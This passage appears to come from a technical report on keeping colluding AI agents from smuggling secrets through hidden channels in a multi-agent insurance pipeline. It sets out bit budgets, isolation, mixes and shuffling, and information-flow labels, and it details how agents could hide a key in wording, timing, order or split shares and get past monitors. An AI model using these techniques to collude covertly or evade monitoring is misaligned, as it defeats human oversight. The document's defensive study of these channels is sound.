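If a recovery test on free-text reports yields 0.19 bits, the true value of b is between 0.19 and 1,720, and sending the key could take anywhere from 1 to 680 messages. Only the upper bound on b can support a safety guarantee. The recovery test is useful for rejecting designs, because a design that leaks too much to an inexperienced pair of colluders will leak at least as much to an experienced pair. When the bounds are this far apart, the designer learns more from restricting the message format than from running more tests.

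### Comparing two readers of the same text

A recovery test measures what a sender and receiver built by the tester can do, but it doesn't show whether the agents already at work are using a hidden channel. A monitor could compare their messages with the cover distribution, but for language models nobody may know what that distribution is. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) instead look at what a message enables its reader to do.

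A tester gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability without the code. Both perform a task with and without the text, and the tester records how much the text improves each one's score. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's improvement minus the trusted model's. Suppose the payment agent's accuracy at guessing a bit of the archive key rises from 50% to 75% after it reads the reports, while a clean copy of the same model stays at 50%. The gap is 25 percentage points, and dividing it by the receiver's own improvement gives a normalised gap of 1, meaning that the trusted model could use none of the information that helped the receiver.

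Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on reasoning traces, the working notes a model writes before its answer. They trained a model to track coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. The notes raised that model's accuracy by 52 points but hardly helped a model without the code, which gave a normalised gap of 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the second model knew half of the code words, and to about zero when it was an identical copy of the first. In another experiment, the gap grew as they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on more examples of enciphered reasoning. Giving the trusted reader more time to think narrowed the gap, because the reader sometimes worked out the code.

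The gap depends heavily on the task. When the researchers scrambled the letters but not the digits in solutions to maths problems, the trusted reader could still find the answers, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large on the same texts when the task was to spot remarks about being evaluated. A tester at the insurer who asked both models to predict claim decisions could easily overlook a leaking key.

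Forbidden information can get through even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. An untrained model predicted the biased decisions from these summaries as well as the trained one did, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Under the insurer's rules, such a signal would still be a hidden channel, because it passes on information the sender has no permission to share.

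The method has other weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. A receiver that suspects a test can pretend not to understand, a trusted reader that is merely less capable than the receiver produces a false alarm, and the test misses information that the receiver saves for later. The experiments used a single model writing to itself, and the method has not yet been tested on messages between agents.

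Split payloads are also harder to measure. If the workers use secret sharing with a threshold of five, four shares reveal nothing about the payload to the payment agent, so a test on four workers' reports finds no gap. The tester must therefore give both readers everything the collector could have gathered.

The gap is also measured in units of task performance, so it can't replace b in the formula. It can be converted to bits when the task is to guess random payload bits, as in a recovery test. A logarithmic score would give bits directly, but Anwar and colleagues avoid it because comparing different models' probabilities is unreliable.

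### From bits to a message budget

The designer can now set a message budget, the number of messages workers may send before the system must replace the secret. The budget must be much smaller than N, because the payment agent can guess the end of a key once it has the rest. For example, a form that carries 5.9 bits needs 22 reports to deliver the full 128-bit key, but 21 reports deliver about 124 bits, and the agent can guess the other four. The budgets below assume that at most 32 bits may leak, which leaves at least 96 unknown. Every figure is an upper bound or follows from one, and the numbers of files, delays and lengths are assumptions for the insurer.

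| Path to the payment agent | What a worker can vary | Most bits | Messages for the whole key | Budget per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 1,000 numbers of 16 bits | 16,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Free-text report | 100 tokens | 1,720 | 1 | 0 |
| Report on a form | 60 permitted combinations | 5.9 | 22 | 5 |
| File access | Which of 16 files to open | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| Length of a report | 8 distinguishable lengths | 3 | 43 | 10 |
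| Timing | 4 distinguishable delays | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| Silence | Whether to report at all | 1 | 128 | 32 |
| Order of eight reports | 40,320 possible orders | 15.3 per batch | 72, in nine batches | 16, in two batches |

For file access a "message" is one opened file, and for silence it is one occasion on which a worker could have reported.

A worker can use several paths at once. If the worker also chooses a file and a delay for each form, the combination carries up to 5.9 + 4 + 2 = 11.9 bits. Sending the key then takes only 11 reports, and the budget falls to two. Some paths overlap, since delaying a report can also change its place in the order. Adding up both overstates the danger, which is safer than understating it.

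No bit budget is possible while the table includes paths that carry free text or hidden states, so those rows need attention first. For a one-bit secret, such as whether a claimant has a particular diagnosis, no budget on any path is small enough. Even if each message is only 75% accurate, a majority vote over five messages with independent errors is right about 90% of the time.

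## Separating agents' contexts

No message budget is small enough to stop a leak when the channel is free text or hidden states, or when the secret is a single bit. In these cases, the safest course is to close the path. Context isolation leaves open only the paths the designer has named. If it closes every path to the collector, the fraction of messages delivered, f, is zero, and the payload cannot get through however many messages are sent.

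### What to separate

Agents in one company often share much more than their message links. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| What agents may share | Example at the insurer | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All workers see the same run number and can use it to agree on who sends which piece | Separate prompts, without values the workers don't need |
| Conversation history | The payment agent can read the workers' whole discussion | Pass on the finished report only |
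| Long-term memory | One worker's note from Monday turns up in another worker's context on Friday | One store per agent |
| Files | The payment agent can list the folder with the workers' drafts | One folder per agent, hidden from the others |
| Tools | A search tool shows recent queries from all its users | Separate accounts and histories |
| Caches | A record loads faster if another agent has just opened it | One cache per agent |
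| Network access | A worker posts to a web page that the payment agent reads | Block everything except named addresses |

Because telling agents in their prompts not to share information does not enforce separation, each agent needs its own process, with its own memory, files and credentials, on a system that refuses all connections by default. A small program outside the agents delivers messages along the named paths. At the insurer, it would accept only reports from the eight workers to the coordinator and from the coordinator to the payment agent. This program is ordinary code, so no wording in a message can change its rules.

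If the agents already share a code from training, isolation can only limit how many messages they have to use it in.

### The cut bound

The paths that remain open set a limit on what can leak. Draw a line with every agent that knows the payload on one side and the collector on the other. Whatever the collector learns about the payload has to cross that line, so the payload cannot exceed what the crossing paths can carry:

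B ≤ n × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ)

where B is the payload in bits, n is the number of rounds, and each C is the number of hidden bits that one of the m crossing paths can carry per round. The number of agents helping on the senders' side does not appear in the formula.

*Generalized Cut-Set Bounds for Broadcast Networks* (2013) contains a short proof that a payload the receiver recovers perfectly can't exceed the sum of the paths' limits. Such a payload must be a function of the messages that crossed the line, so it can't contain more information than they do. Together, the messages contain at most the sum of what each contains alone, and each path limits how much its own messages can contain. The sum overstates the leak when messages overlap, for example when several workers send the same bits. In *Cut-Set Bounds on Network Information Flow* (2013), the bound for general networks reduces to the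 sum of the paths' limits when every link is error-free and connects only two nodes.

The bound holds for every line that separates the payload from the collector, so the designer can use the line with the lowest total. For one payload and one collector, senders with a good enough code can reach that total, by the max-flow min-cut theorem. Messages going back from the collector's side don't count towards it, although senders can use them to learn which pieces are missing. Timing and silence do count, because they also carry information across the line.

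Suppose each message in the insurer's system carries 4 hidden bits. In a star, the workers message the coordinator, and only the coordinator messages the payment agent. In a chain, one report passes through all eight workers and the coordinator before reaching the payment agent. In a full mesh, every agent can message every other.

| Layout | Links | Messages reaching the payment agent per round | Hidden bits it receives per round | Rounds for the 128-bit key | Most hidden bits any agent receives per round |
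|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, coordinator forwards eight reports | 9 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| Star, coordinator merges them into one message | 9 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Chain | 9 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| Full mesh | 45 | 9 | 36 | 4 | 36 |

In every layout, 32 messages must reach the payment agent. The chain takes longer only because it also delivers one honest report per round instead of eight. Merging eight claims into one message is an improvement because the message carries only 4 hidden bits in total, provided its format gives the coordinator no more freedom than a single report would.

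In a star, everything the workers send to the payment agent passes through the coordinator, so a single filter there covers all eight workers. The weakness, shown in the last column, is that the coordinator also receives 32 hidden bits per round. If it is compromised, it has the whole key after four rounds, even when its outgoing link carries almost nothing. The boundary that matters is then the one between the workers and the coordinator. The insurer could replace the coordinator with fixed code that checks reports and keeps no copies, or use two coordinators with four workers each, so that either one would need eight rounds to collect the key. A mesh is worse on both counts, because it has no common checkpoint and any of the ten agents could collect the bits equally well.

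### Stopping a split payload, and how relays undo it

Isolation can stop a threshold split completely. Suppose the insurer splits the archive key into eight shares, any five of which rebuild it, and gives each worker one share so that no worker can open the archive alone. If only four workers have a path to the payment agent, that agent can never hold more than four shares. If the splitting scheme has perfect secrecy, four shares reveal nothing about the key, however many messages those workers send.

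This works only if the insurer has divided the secret in advance, using a scheme with perfect secrecy. In the original pipeline every worker holds the whole key, so one worker, or four connected workers, could send all of it in 32 messages. With an erasure code, the payment agent could guess what four pieces leave out.

A single relay is enough to undo the protection. If a fifth worker can message one of the connected workers, it can pass on its share in 32 messages carrying 4 bits each. The payment agent then receives its five shares in the usual 160 messages, 40 from each connected worker instead of 32. Shared case notes or a common cache could also act as the relay. A designer who relies on a threshold therefore has to close the paths between workers as carefully as those to the collector, and eight workers form 28 pairs.

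### The wiring diagram and the paths agents actually use

The cut bound depends on an accurate list of paths. In an October 2026 study, Ogundoyin and Ikram tested how the arrangement of agents affects who receives private data. The study covers accidental disclosure but not collusion, so it measures how far information travels when nobody is trying to hide it.

Researchers ran each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios in six arrangements: the original pair of agents, a seven-agent star, meshes of four, seven and ten agents, and a seven-agent hierarchy with two levels of coordinators. The agents added to the original pair had no permission to see the private value. Without an attack, the value still reached at least one added agent in 35.3% of scenarios in the star, about 45% in the meshes and 49.9% in the hierarchy. With an attack on the internal channels, the rate in the hierarchy was 52.2%.

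The paper summarises this as a rise from 0% to 52.2%, but a pair has no added agents, so its figure has to be 0%. Comparing the star with the hierarchy is more informative. Adding agents to a mesh made no clear difference (45.6% with four agents and 44.7% with ten). The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure hardly changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%, so the arrangement mainly affected who received the value. The paper also reports that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84–86% of scenarios. This is hard to reconcile with the 60.6% to 62.8% range, because every such case ought to count as an unauthorised disclosure.

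The ranking of the layouts did not hold for other models or software. Across the larger arrangements, the rate was 57–66% with GPT-5-mini but only 9–12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran the scenarios in eight frameworks, the software libraries that start agents and pass messages between them. With the same model and tasks, leakage ranged from 0.29% in Google ADK to 43.38% in AutoGen, a difference that a designer would miss by comparing only layouts. Four frameworks leaked between 21% and 43%, and the other four leaked less than 0.7%.

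Ogundoyin and Ikram think one likely reason is that AutoGen's agents have to repeat a value in each message for it to travel further, while LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. They have not shown that this is the only explanation. In traces from the hierarchy, AutoGen's added agents received the value in 34.0% of runs when at least one of them was a single step from the agent that first read it, but in only 2.8% when all were two or more steps away. In LangGraph the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%, so extra steps gave no protection.

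Agents can also pass information through shared state, which the wiring diagram omits, so the cut used to calculate the bound must include it. AutoGen's low figure shouldn't reassure a designer worried about collusion, because a colluding relay would deliberately pass on the details that honest agents drop when they summarise.

The researchers also looked for accidental split payloads by checking 172,949 pairs of agents for cases in which two views together revealed a value that neither contained alone. They confirmed none. The test would have missed a deliberate split with a threshold of five, because no pair of shares reveals anything.

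### Deciding who may receive what

Some paths between agents have to stay open, and the system's designers must decide what may pass to whom on each one. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that looks for private values in a message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes any the recipient may not have. They compared it with blanket redaction, which removes every private value it detects.

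In 405 held-out test scenarios, unauthorised recipients could read 96.7% of the protected values without a filter, 29.25% with the recipient-based filter and 28.3% with blanket redaction. The recipient-based filter kept 94.1% of the permitted disclosures, while blanket redaction kept 20.5%, but only ten scenarios contained any permitted disclosures, so this advantage rests on a small sample. The results also list 0% of permitted disclosures kept without a filter, when all of them should have been kept. Knowing the recipient added little in this test, since a simpler version that ignored the recipient and used a fixed list of permitted fields left 29.81% of the protected values exposed and kept every permitted disclosure.

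Values the filter never detected accounted for 95.5% of the remaining exposure. The filter would do even worse against a hidden payload, because a share of the payload carried by the choice of phrasing contains no private value to find. A stricter rule, which blocks a value if the recipient has any path to an unauthorised agent, blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures in a small check, most likely because many possible paths are never used. Removing unneeded paths beforehand would let the strict rule pass more honest messages.

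Information-flow labels avoid the detection problem because they follow data from its source. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the idea to Denning in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in FIDES, a program that runs an agent's model queries and tool calls. Each piece of data carries a label listing who may read it, and when two pieces are combined, only readers on both lists may read the result. For example, if only the workers may read the archive key, but both the workers and the payment agent may read claim findings, then only the workers may read a text based on both.

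Nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the model's context. Before a tool call sends data, a fixed check compares the label with the people or agents who can read the destination. Once a worker had read the archive key, this check would stop all its reports to the payment agent, including honest ones and any with bits hidden in their phrasing.

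FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. A worker could ask the archive tool to open claim 17 with the stored key, and the program would insert the key without the worker seeing it. The worker has no key to leak, which is better protection than any message count. If none of the eight workers needs to see the key, this should be the insurer's first change.

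A worker does have to read some secrets, such as a diagnosis. For these, FIDES can put a question to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only in a fixed format. The label records the format, so a rule can allow the release of a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit. A similar rule could allow the release of the insurer's 5.9-bit form. These limits help protect long secrets, but even one bit is too much to leak about the diagnosis.

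The guarantee covers only data that flows directly into a message or tool call. An observer can still learn something from the choice and order of an agent's calls, and the model doesn't cover timing or message size. Preventing all such inferences would roughly mean barring an agent from any publicly visible action after it reads anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The file access, order and timing channels in the insurer's budget table therefore remain open.

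The experiments tested resistance to prompt injection, in which text from an outside source gives an agent instructions. They did not test resistance to collusion. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With label checks on, none succeeded after the researchers removed misjudged cases. Averaged over four simulated workplaces in runs without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without label checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks. With the stronger model o1, its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 points to 16.

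### Memory resets

A collector with months to gather the pieces can recover a key even through a narrow path. Clearing the payment agent's history, memory and files after every eight reports would limit it to 32 hidden bits at a time (8 reports × 4 bits), the most that the earlier budgets allow to leak. This would hinder perfect secret sharing most, because the payment agent would need 160 reports between two resets, compared with 35 for an erasure code.

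The limit fails if the payment agent can save the pieces somewhere that survives the reset. The insurer's payment agent deals with outside banks, and if each payment instruction can carry 4 hidden bits, an outsider collecting them will have the key after 32 payments, however often the agent is reset. The outgoing path therefore needs its own budget.

Resets can also disrupt the code. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the receiver's history erased hidden meanings learned over repeated exchanges. A reset can't remove a code that both agents got from training or a common prompt. The same agents can also build a new code if the time between resets is long enough, which is one reason to rotate partners as well. The drawback is that agents do less accurate work when they can't keep or share facts.

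### Testing the isolation

Agents that are meant to be isolated may still be able to communicate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces these exchanges to an internal service for installing software and announces more isolated sandboxes.

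Designers should therefore try to break the isolation before they rely on it. The insurer's ten agents form 90 pairs of sender and receiver, and the pipeline permits messages in only nine of them, so the other 81 should carry nothing. To check this, a tester can place a random marker in one agent's context and instruct that agent to pass it on, while instructing the others to find it by any means available inside the test environment. The tester then repeats this with each agent as the sender. Using random single bits, scored as in a recovery test, would also reveal signals that carry little information, such as timing.

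Agents that never succeed in testing may still succeed later if they try often enough. If a pair of agents fails in all 300 trials, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, agents that try 100 times have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt has to be under 0.01%, and confirming this with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a success. The results also apply only to the agents tested, so a more capable model, a new tool or a different framework requires a new test.

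## Random routing and shuffling of messages

Isolation has to leave open the paths that honest work needs, but the system can still make it harder for a collector to gather the pieces of a payload or put them in order on those paths. Three measures do this. With random routing, the system picks a recipient at random for each message. With partner rotation, agents keep the same partners for a set period and then switch. With a batch shuffle, the recipient stays the same, but the system holds back a group of messages and delivers them in random order without sender names. Random routing and partner rotation lower f, the fraction of messages that reach the collector, while a batch shuffle lowers b, the number of hidden bits that each message delivers.

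### Mixes were built to protect senders

Shuffling goes back to *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981), which describes how a computer called a mix can hide who writes to whom from an observer who sees all the traffic. The sender encrypts a message for the recipient, adds the address, and encrypts the result again for the mix. The mix removes the outer layer of encryption, waits until it has a batch, and sends the batch on. The observer can't match incoming and outgoing items because they are all the same size and look different after decryption. Users who don't trust a single mix can send their mail through several in a row, and one honest mix is enough to protect them.

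Chaum's mix sorts each batch alphabetically instead of shuffling it. Sorting destroys the senders' order just as well, and it is safer for the insurer because a compromised shuffler could hide information in the order it chooses. The order of *n* packets can carry log₂(*n*!) bits, according to *Protocol-independent Detection of "Messaging Ordering" Network Covert Channels* (2021). For a batch of 100 that is 525 bits, enough for four archive keys. Sorting leaves the shuffler no choice of order, and anyone can check that a batch is sorted.

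Chaum's guarantees do not carry over unchanged to hidden channels, because a mix protects honest senders from an observer, while the insurer distrusts the senders. *Covert Channels and Anonymizing Networks* (Moskowitz, Newman and colleagues, 2003) analyses a user, Alice, who sends mail through a mix together with honest users. An eavesdropper can only count the messages that leave the mix in each time step, and Alice signals to the eavesdropper by sending a message or staying silent. If Alice is the only user, she leaks one bit per step. Honest users make the count less informative, but they never reduce the leak to zero. It is at least 0.098 bits per step with seven honest users and 0.028 with 25, so leaking the 128-bit key would take at most about 1,300 or 4,500 steps. The leak is smallest when each honest user sends in half of the steps, and grows when honest traffic is lighter or heavier.

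If all eight of the insurer's workers collude, there are no honest workers whose reports would add noise to the count. The payment agent sees between zero and eight reports per round, which gives 3.2 bits, so the workers can send the key in 41 rounds even if every report is identical. Chaum's solution is for each participant to supply the same number of messages to every batch, adding dummies where necessary. Newman, Nalla and Moskowitz propose judging a mix by the capacity of the hidden channel from a sender behind it to an observer. The usual measure, the number of people who could have sent a message, can be high even when this channel is open.

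### Random routing

Suppose the insurer runs ten payment agents, one of them compromised, and a program outside the agents picks one at random for each report. The compromised agent receives a tenth of the reports on average, so at the assumed 4 bits per message the count becomes

N ≥ 128 / (4 × 0.1) = 320

instead of 32. The workers don't know which reports will reach the collector, so they need a good erasure code to get near this figure. For a 99% chance that 32 reports arrive, they have to send about 460. If they simply repeated each of the 32 pieces, the same certainty would take 77 copies of each, or 2,464 reports.

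Random routing helps less when several payment agents are compromised and can pool the reports they receive. With two such agents, the number of reports the workers must send falls to 160. With five it falls to 64, and with all ten it returns to 32. All ten could realistically be compromised, because they are probably copies of one model, and a code learned in training would be present in every copy. Preventing them from pooling helps, but the workers then need only one of the ten to collect 32 reports, which typically happens after they have sent about 240.

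Random routing does little to stop workers from leaking a one-bit secret, such as a diagnosis. If they put the bit in each of 22 reports, the collector receives at least one of those reports 90% of the time.

The program must pick the random recipient after the worker has finished the report. A worker that knows the recipient in advance can write honest reports to the nine other agents and hide bits only in those for the collector. Sending the key still takes about 320 reports, but only 32 of them are doctored, so the monitor has far fewer to detect. Letting workers choose the recipient is worse, because the choice is then a signal to anyone who can see the traffic. Moskowitz and colleagues put the capacity of this signal at log₂(*M* + 1) bits for *M* recipients, counting silence as one more option. For ten payment agents that is 3.5 bits, almost as many as a worker can hide in the report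 itself.

### Partner rotation

Over a full cycle, rotation gives the collector the same tenth of the reports, but they arrive together. If the eight workers together send 40 reports to one payment agent before moving on to the next, the collector gets the whole key in its first turn, since it needs only 32 reports. If they move on after eight reports, the collector gets 32 hidden bits per turn and needs four turns. The other nine agents receive 72 reports between the collector's turns, so the workers send at least 248 reports before the collector has the key.

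Short turns work well with regular key replacement. If the insurer replaces the key after each cycle of 80 reports, no payment agent can receive more than 32 bits of any one key, which is the most the earlier budgets allow to leak. Random routing doesn't guarantee this limit, because the compromised agent receives eight of the 80 reports on average but receives 13 or more, carrying at least 52 bits, about 5% of the time.

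Agents can learn the rotation schedule. Workers who know when the collector's turn comes can write honestly until then, so the system should draw the order of turns at random and hide it from them.

Like a memory reset, rotation may also disrupt codes that agents develop while working together, because a new partner would presumably have to learn them from scratch. No published experiment appears to have tested this for rotation.

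### Counting what survives a shuffle

Suppose a worker can choose between two wordings, X and Y. Three reports in a known order can form eight sequences, from XXX to YYY, and so carry 3 bits. After a shuffle, the payment agent can tell only how many of the three reports used Y. That count can be zero, one, two or three, so it can carry only 2 bits.

With more wordings, what survives is the number of times each one occurs. To count the possible results, picture the *N* messages as dots in a row, sorted by wording, with a bar between one wording and the next. For *A* wordings there are *A* − 1 bars, so the row has *N* + *A* − 1 places, and choosing the places for the bars fixes the result. The messages can therefore carry at most

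log₂ C(*N* + *A* − 1, *A* − 1) bits

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Makur (2020), in *Coding Theorems for Noisy Permutation Channels*, uses the same count to explain why the number of possible payloads grows so slowly when order is lost. If order survives, twice as many messages carry twice as many bits. After a shuffle, doubling the number of messages adds at most *A* − 1 bits, which is 15 bits for 16 wordings and a single bit for two.

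The table shows the formula's results for the 128-bit key, assuming every message in a batch comes from a colluding worker. In a full shuffle, all the messages form one batch.

| Hidden bits per message | Messages in order | Messages in one full shuffle | Batches of 100 | Batches of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 wordings) | 128 | 2¹²⁸ − 1 | 20 | 41 |
| 4 (16 wordings) | 32 | about 2,370 | 3 | 7 |
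| 5.9 (a form with 60 versions) | 22 | 75 | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With 16 wordings, shuffling all the messages together raises the number needed to send the 128-bit key from 32 to about 2,370. No insurer would wait for that many reports, and shuffling in smaller batches protects less because the order of the batches survives. A batch of 100 carries about 61 bits, so sending the full key takes three batches, or 300 messages. However, two batches carry 122 bits and the payment agent could guess the other six, so a cautious designer would assume that 200 messages are enough. With only two wordings, a batch of 100 carries 6.7 bits, and sending the key takes 2,000 messages instead of the 128 needed without shuffling.

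With 32-bit messages, shuffling raises the number of messages needed only from four to five. In practice, four are still enough, because the payment agent can try all 24 possible orders on an encrypted file. Shuffling is therefore strong only when each message carries few bits, and a designer should reduce message size before relying on it.

Senders can also number the pieces if each message is long enough to hold a sequence number. Makur notes that this turns the problem back into ordinary coding. Engineers who store data in DNA number the molecules because they are stored in a pool with no order. *Capacity Results for the Noisy Shuffling Channel* (2019) shows that putting an index in each molecule is the best possible scheme over a wide range of conditions.

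*DNA storage* research also shows how shuffling combines with random routing when messages are wide. According to *DNA-Based Storage* (2020), the fraction of the stored bits that a reader can recover is at most

(1 − *q*) × (1 − 1/β)

where *q* is the fraction of molecules that the reader never sees and β is the length of a molecule in bits divided by log₂ of the number of molecules. Suppose workers send 1,024 messages with 20 hidden bits each. A number from 1 to 1,024 takes 10 bits, so β is 2 and shuffling costs the senders half their capacity. If random routing also sends nine messages out of ten elsewhere, 5% is left.

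When β is below 1, a message is too short to hold its own number and the formula gives a capacity of zero. Zero capacity means that the fraction of bits recovered shrinks towards zero as batches grow, but some bits still get through. Numbering 100 messages takes 6.6 bits, so β is below 1 for the insurer's 4-bit messages, yet a batch of 100 still carries 61 of its 400 bits. As a quick test, a designer can check whether b is well below log₂ of the batch size. The 5.9-bit form is only just below the 6.6 bits needed for a batch of 100, and such a batch carries 147 bits, more than the whole key.

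Shuffling even a small batch lets the insurer use a key for more messages. If at most 32 bits of the key may leak, the insurer has to replace it after eight 4-bit messages in a known order. A shuffled batch of 20 such messages carries just under 32 bits, so the key can last for all 20.

Chaum's mix also discards repeated items, because a repeat would let an observer match input with output. Where repeats add nothing, as with alerts that a bank's system is down, discarding them also limits a hidden channel. The collector learns only which of the 16 wordings appeared, which is at most 16 bits per batch regardless of batch size, and sending the key takes eight batches instead of three. The insurer can't discard repeated claim reports, because two identical approvals mean two payments.

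### Shuffling with noise

The table covers only the case where every message arrives as the worker wrote it. Paraphrasing, copying errors and honest reports in the same batch all change the counts, which greatly reduces how much hidden information the senders can convey once the messages have been shuffled.

Suppose the workers send 100 reports in two wordings, X and Y, and each report has a 10% chance of arriving in the other wording. The payment agent's count of Ys then typically differs from its expected value by about three. For the agent to read the signal correctly about 95% of the time, the workers have to use expected counts about 12 apart. Those counts can only range from 10 to 90, so there is room for seven, and the batch carries 2.8 bits instead of the 6.7 it could carry if no wordings changed. With 10,000 reports, the typical error is 30 and there is room for 67 counts, so a hundred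 times as many messages give the workers only about ten times as many signals.

Information theorists call this arrangement a noisy permutation channel: random errors change some of the messages, and a random permutation then destroys their order. For *A* messages without noise, the number of bits that *N* messages can carry grows like (*A* − 1) × log₂ *N*. With noise, Makur proved that it grows at least as fast as

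(*r* − 1)/2 × log₂ *N*

where *r* is the rank of the table that lists, for each message sent, the probability of every message that could arrive. If no row of the table is a weighted sum of the others, *r* equals *A*. If a paraphraser treats two wordings exactly alike, their rows are the same and *r* falls by one. Tang and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Capacity of Noisy Permutation Channels*, proved that senders can do no better than Makur's formula whenever any message has some chance of arriving as any other.

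For 16 wordings, noise therefore cuts the factor in front of the logarithm from 15 to 7.5. Not all noise meets the condition, since a paraphraser may change the wording of a report but never turn an approval into a refusal. For noise that only changes a message into another in the same group, Tang and Polyanskiy give the factor (*r* + β − 2)/2, where β is now the number of groups. With two groups, eight wordings for approvals and eight for refusals, the factor is 8.

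They also cover messages that disappear at random, as some do for the collector when the system combines random routing with a shuffle. The factor is (*A* − 1)/2 for any missing fraction strictly between zero and one. Losing some messages makes the counts uncertain in much the same way as changing messages does.

These results describe very long runs, so message counts calculated directly from them can be far off. Without noise, the factor 15 alone gives about 370 messages for the key, but the exact formula gives 2,370. With noise, the factor 7.5 gives about 137,000, and the true figure could be far from that. The long-run formula also leaves out the amount of noise, which matters in practice. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *New Upper Bounds for Noisy Permutation Channels*, found that with two possible messages and a fixed number sent, less noise gives a higher upper bound on the payload.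 Feng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Volume-Refined Achievability and Converse Approximations for Noisy Permutation Channels*, derived sharper estimates for hundreds to thousands of messages, but their upper and lower estimates still differ by an amount that depends on the channel. Until someone has calculated both for a given system, the noise-free count is safer to plan with.

Shuffling whole rounds is much weaker than shuffling single reports, because reports that stay together act as one message, which has more possible values with each extra colluding worker. Suppose eight workers each choose between two wordings for 100 rounds. If the system shuffles the rounds but keeps each round's reports together, the payment agent can count the Ys in every round, and 38 bits survive when there is no noise. If the system mixes all 800 reports, only 9.6 bits survive. Lu and Makur (2023), in *Permutation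 Capacity Region of Adder Multiple-Access Channels*, prove a similar result with noise. When the symbols of several senders are added together before the shuffle, the total capacity grows in proportion to the number of senders.

### How the order comes back

Shuffling protects only if nothing in the messages reveals their original order. Claim reports normally contain a claim number. If the workers and the payment agent know the list of claims, the claim numbers identify the pieces of the key without using any hidden bits, so the key once again takes 32 reports to send.

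Weaker clues also make shuffling less effective. Suppose each report in a batch of 100 names one of four regions, with 25 reports from each. The payment agent can sort the reports by region, so the system has in effect shuffled four batches of 25. Together these carry about 141 bits instead of 61, which is enough for the whole key. If the system leaves the eight workers' names on the reports, the batch carries about 197 bits. Removing the names protects the key more than reordering the reports does.

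The system could replace each claim number with a random ticket after the worker finishes the report. Fixed code outside the agents would later match the payment agent's decision to the claim. Dates, amounts and names would need the same treatment, since each can serve as a label. With all of these hidden, the payment agent may have so little left to judge that fixed code could do its job.

Replies can also restore order. If the payment agent answers each report and the worker waits for the answer before sending the next piece, the pieces arrive in separate batches, and the shuffle does not change the order of the batches. Chaum's system lets the recipient reply through a single-use return address without learning who wrote, but the worker still learns that the message arrived. Holding replies until the end of a job or sending them at fixed times would be safer.

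Shuffling can disrupt collusion that a search for suspicious wording would miss. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports work by Guo and colleagues in which agents colluded through statements that were each true and harmless, with the signal carried by their order. A detector for hidden text would find nothing in these messages, but shuffling them would destroy the signal unless dates or references in the statements revealed the original order.

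Small batches are probably the hardest limit for an agent system. *Millimix* (Jakobsson and Juels, 1999) describes a mix designed for small batches, where "small" means several thousand items or fewer. The insurer's eight workers produce eight reports per round, and shuffling those raises the count for the key only from 32 messages to 56. A batch of 100 would not fill until the thirteenth round, when the first reports would have waited 12 rounds. A full shuffle of 2,370 reports would take almost 300 rounds. Such delays may be acceptable for routine claims but not for urgent ones, and work in which each message depends on the last can't be shuffled without losing quality.

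### Keeping a sealed record

Removing the names also removes the record of who sent each message. If the payment agent receives a forged report, the insurer needs to know which worker wrote it. A monitor that looks for patterns across agents also needs the original order, because the shuffle that hides the payload from the collector would otherwise hide the channel from the monitor just as effectively.

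The mix should therefore keep a sealed record that links each delivered report to its sender, original position and time of arrival. Chaum's design already includes the mechanisms for this. Senders can get signed receipts for what they submit, and each mix signs its output batch, so a sender can prove that a message went missing. If a client defaults on a payment, the mixes can work together to trace that client's pseudonym to the original application without exposing anyone else.

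The insurer could divide the power to open its record in the same way, so that no single program can undo the shuffle. The pooled monitor would need regular access to the whole record, while an investigator could open single entries. The monitor should run outside the agents' network and send the agents no detailed alerts, because an alert that names a worker and a report would reveal to the collector part of the order that the shuffle hid.

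## Limits on message length, rate and timing

Shuffling works well only when each message carries few hidden bits, and the simplest way to reduce that number is to shorten the messages. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each token carries one hidden bit. A 200-token report can then hold the whole 128-bit archive key. If the system limits reports to 20 tokens, each holds only 20 bits, and sending the key takes seven reports.

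The workers need 128 tokens in both cases. A cap on message length therefore slows the channel in proportion but never closes it. The cap has no effect if a worker is allowed to split a 200-token report across ten short messages, so the system has to limit the tokens per claim as well as per message.

The result also depends heavily on how many bits a token can carry.

| Hidden bits per token | Messages for the key at 200 tokens each | Messages for the key at 20 tokens each |
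|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 64 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
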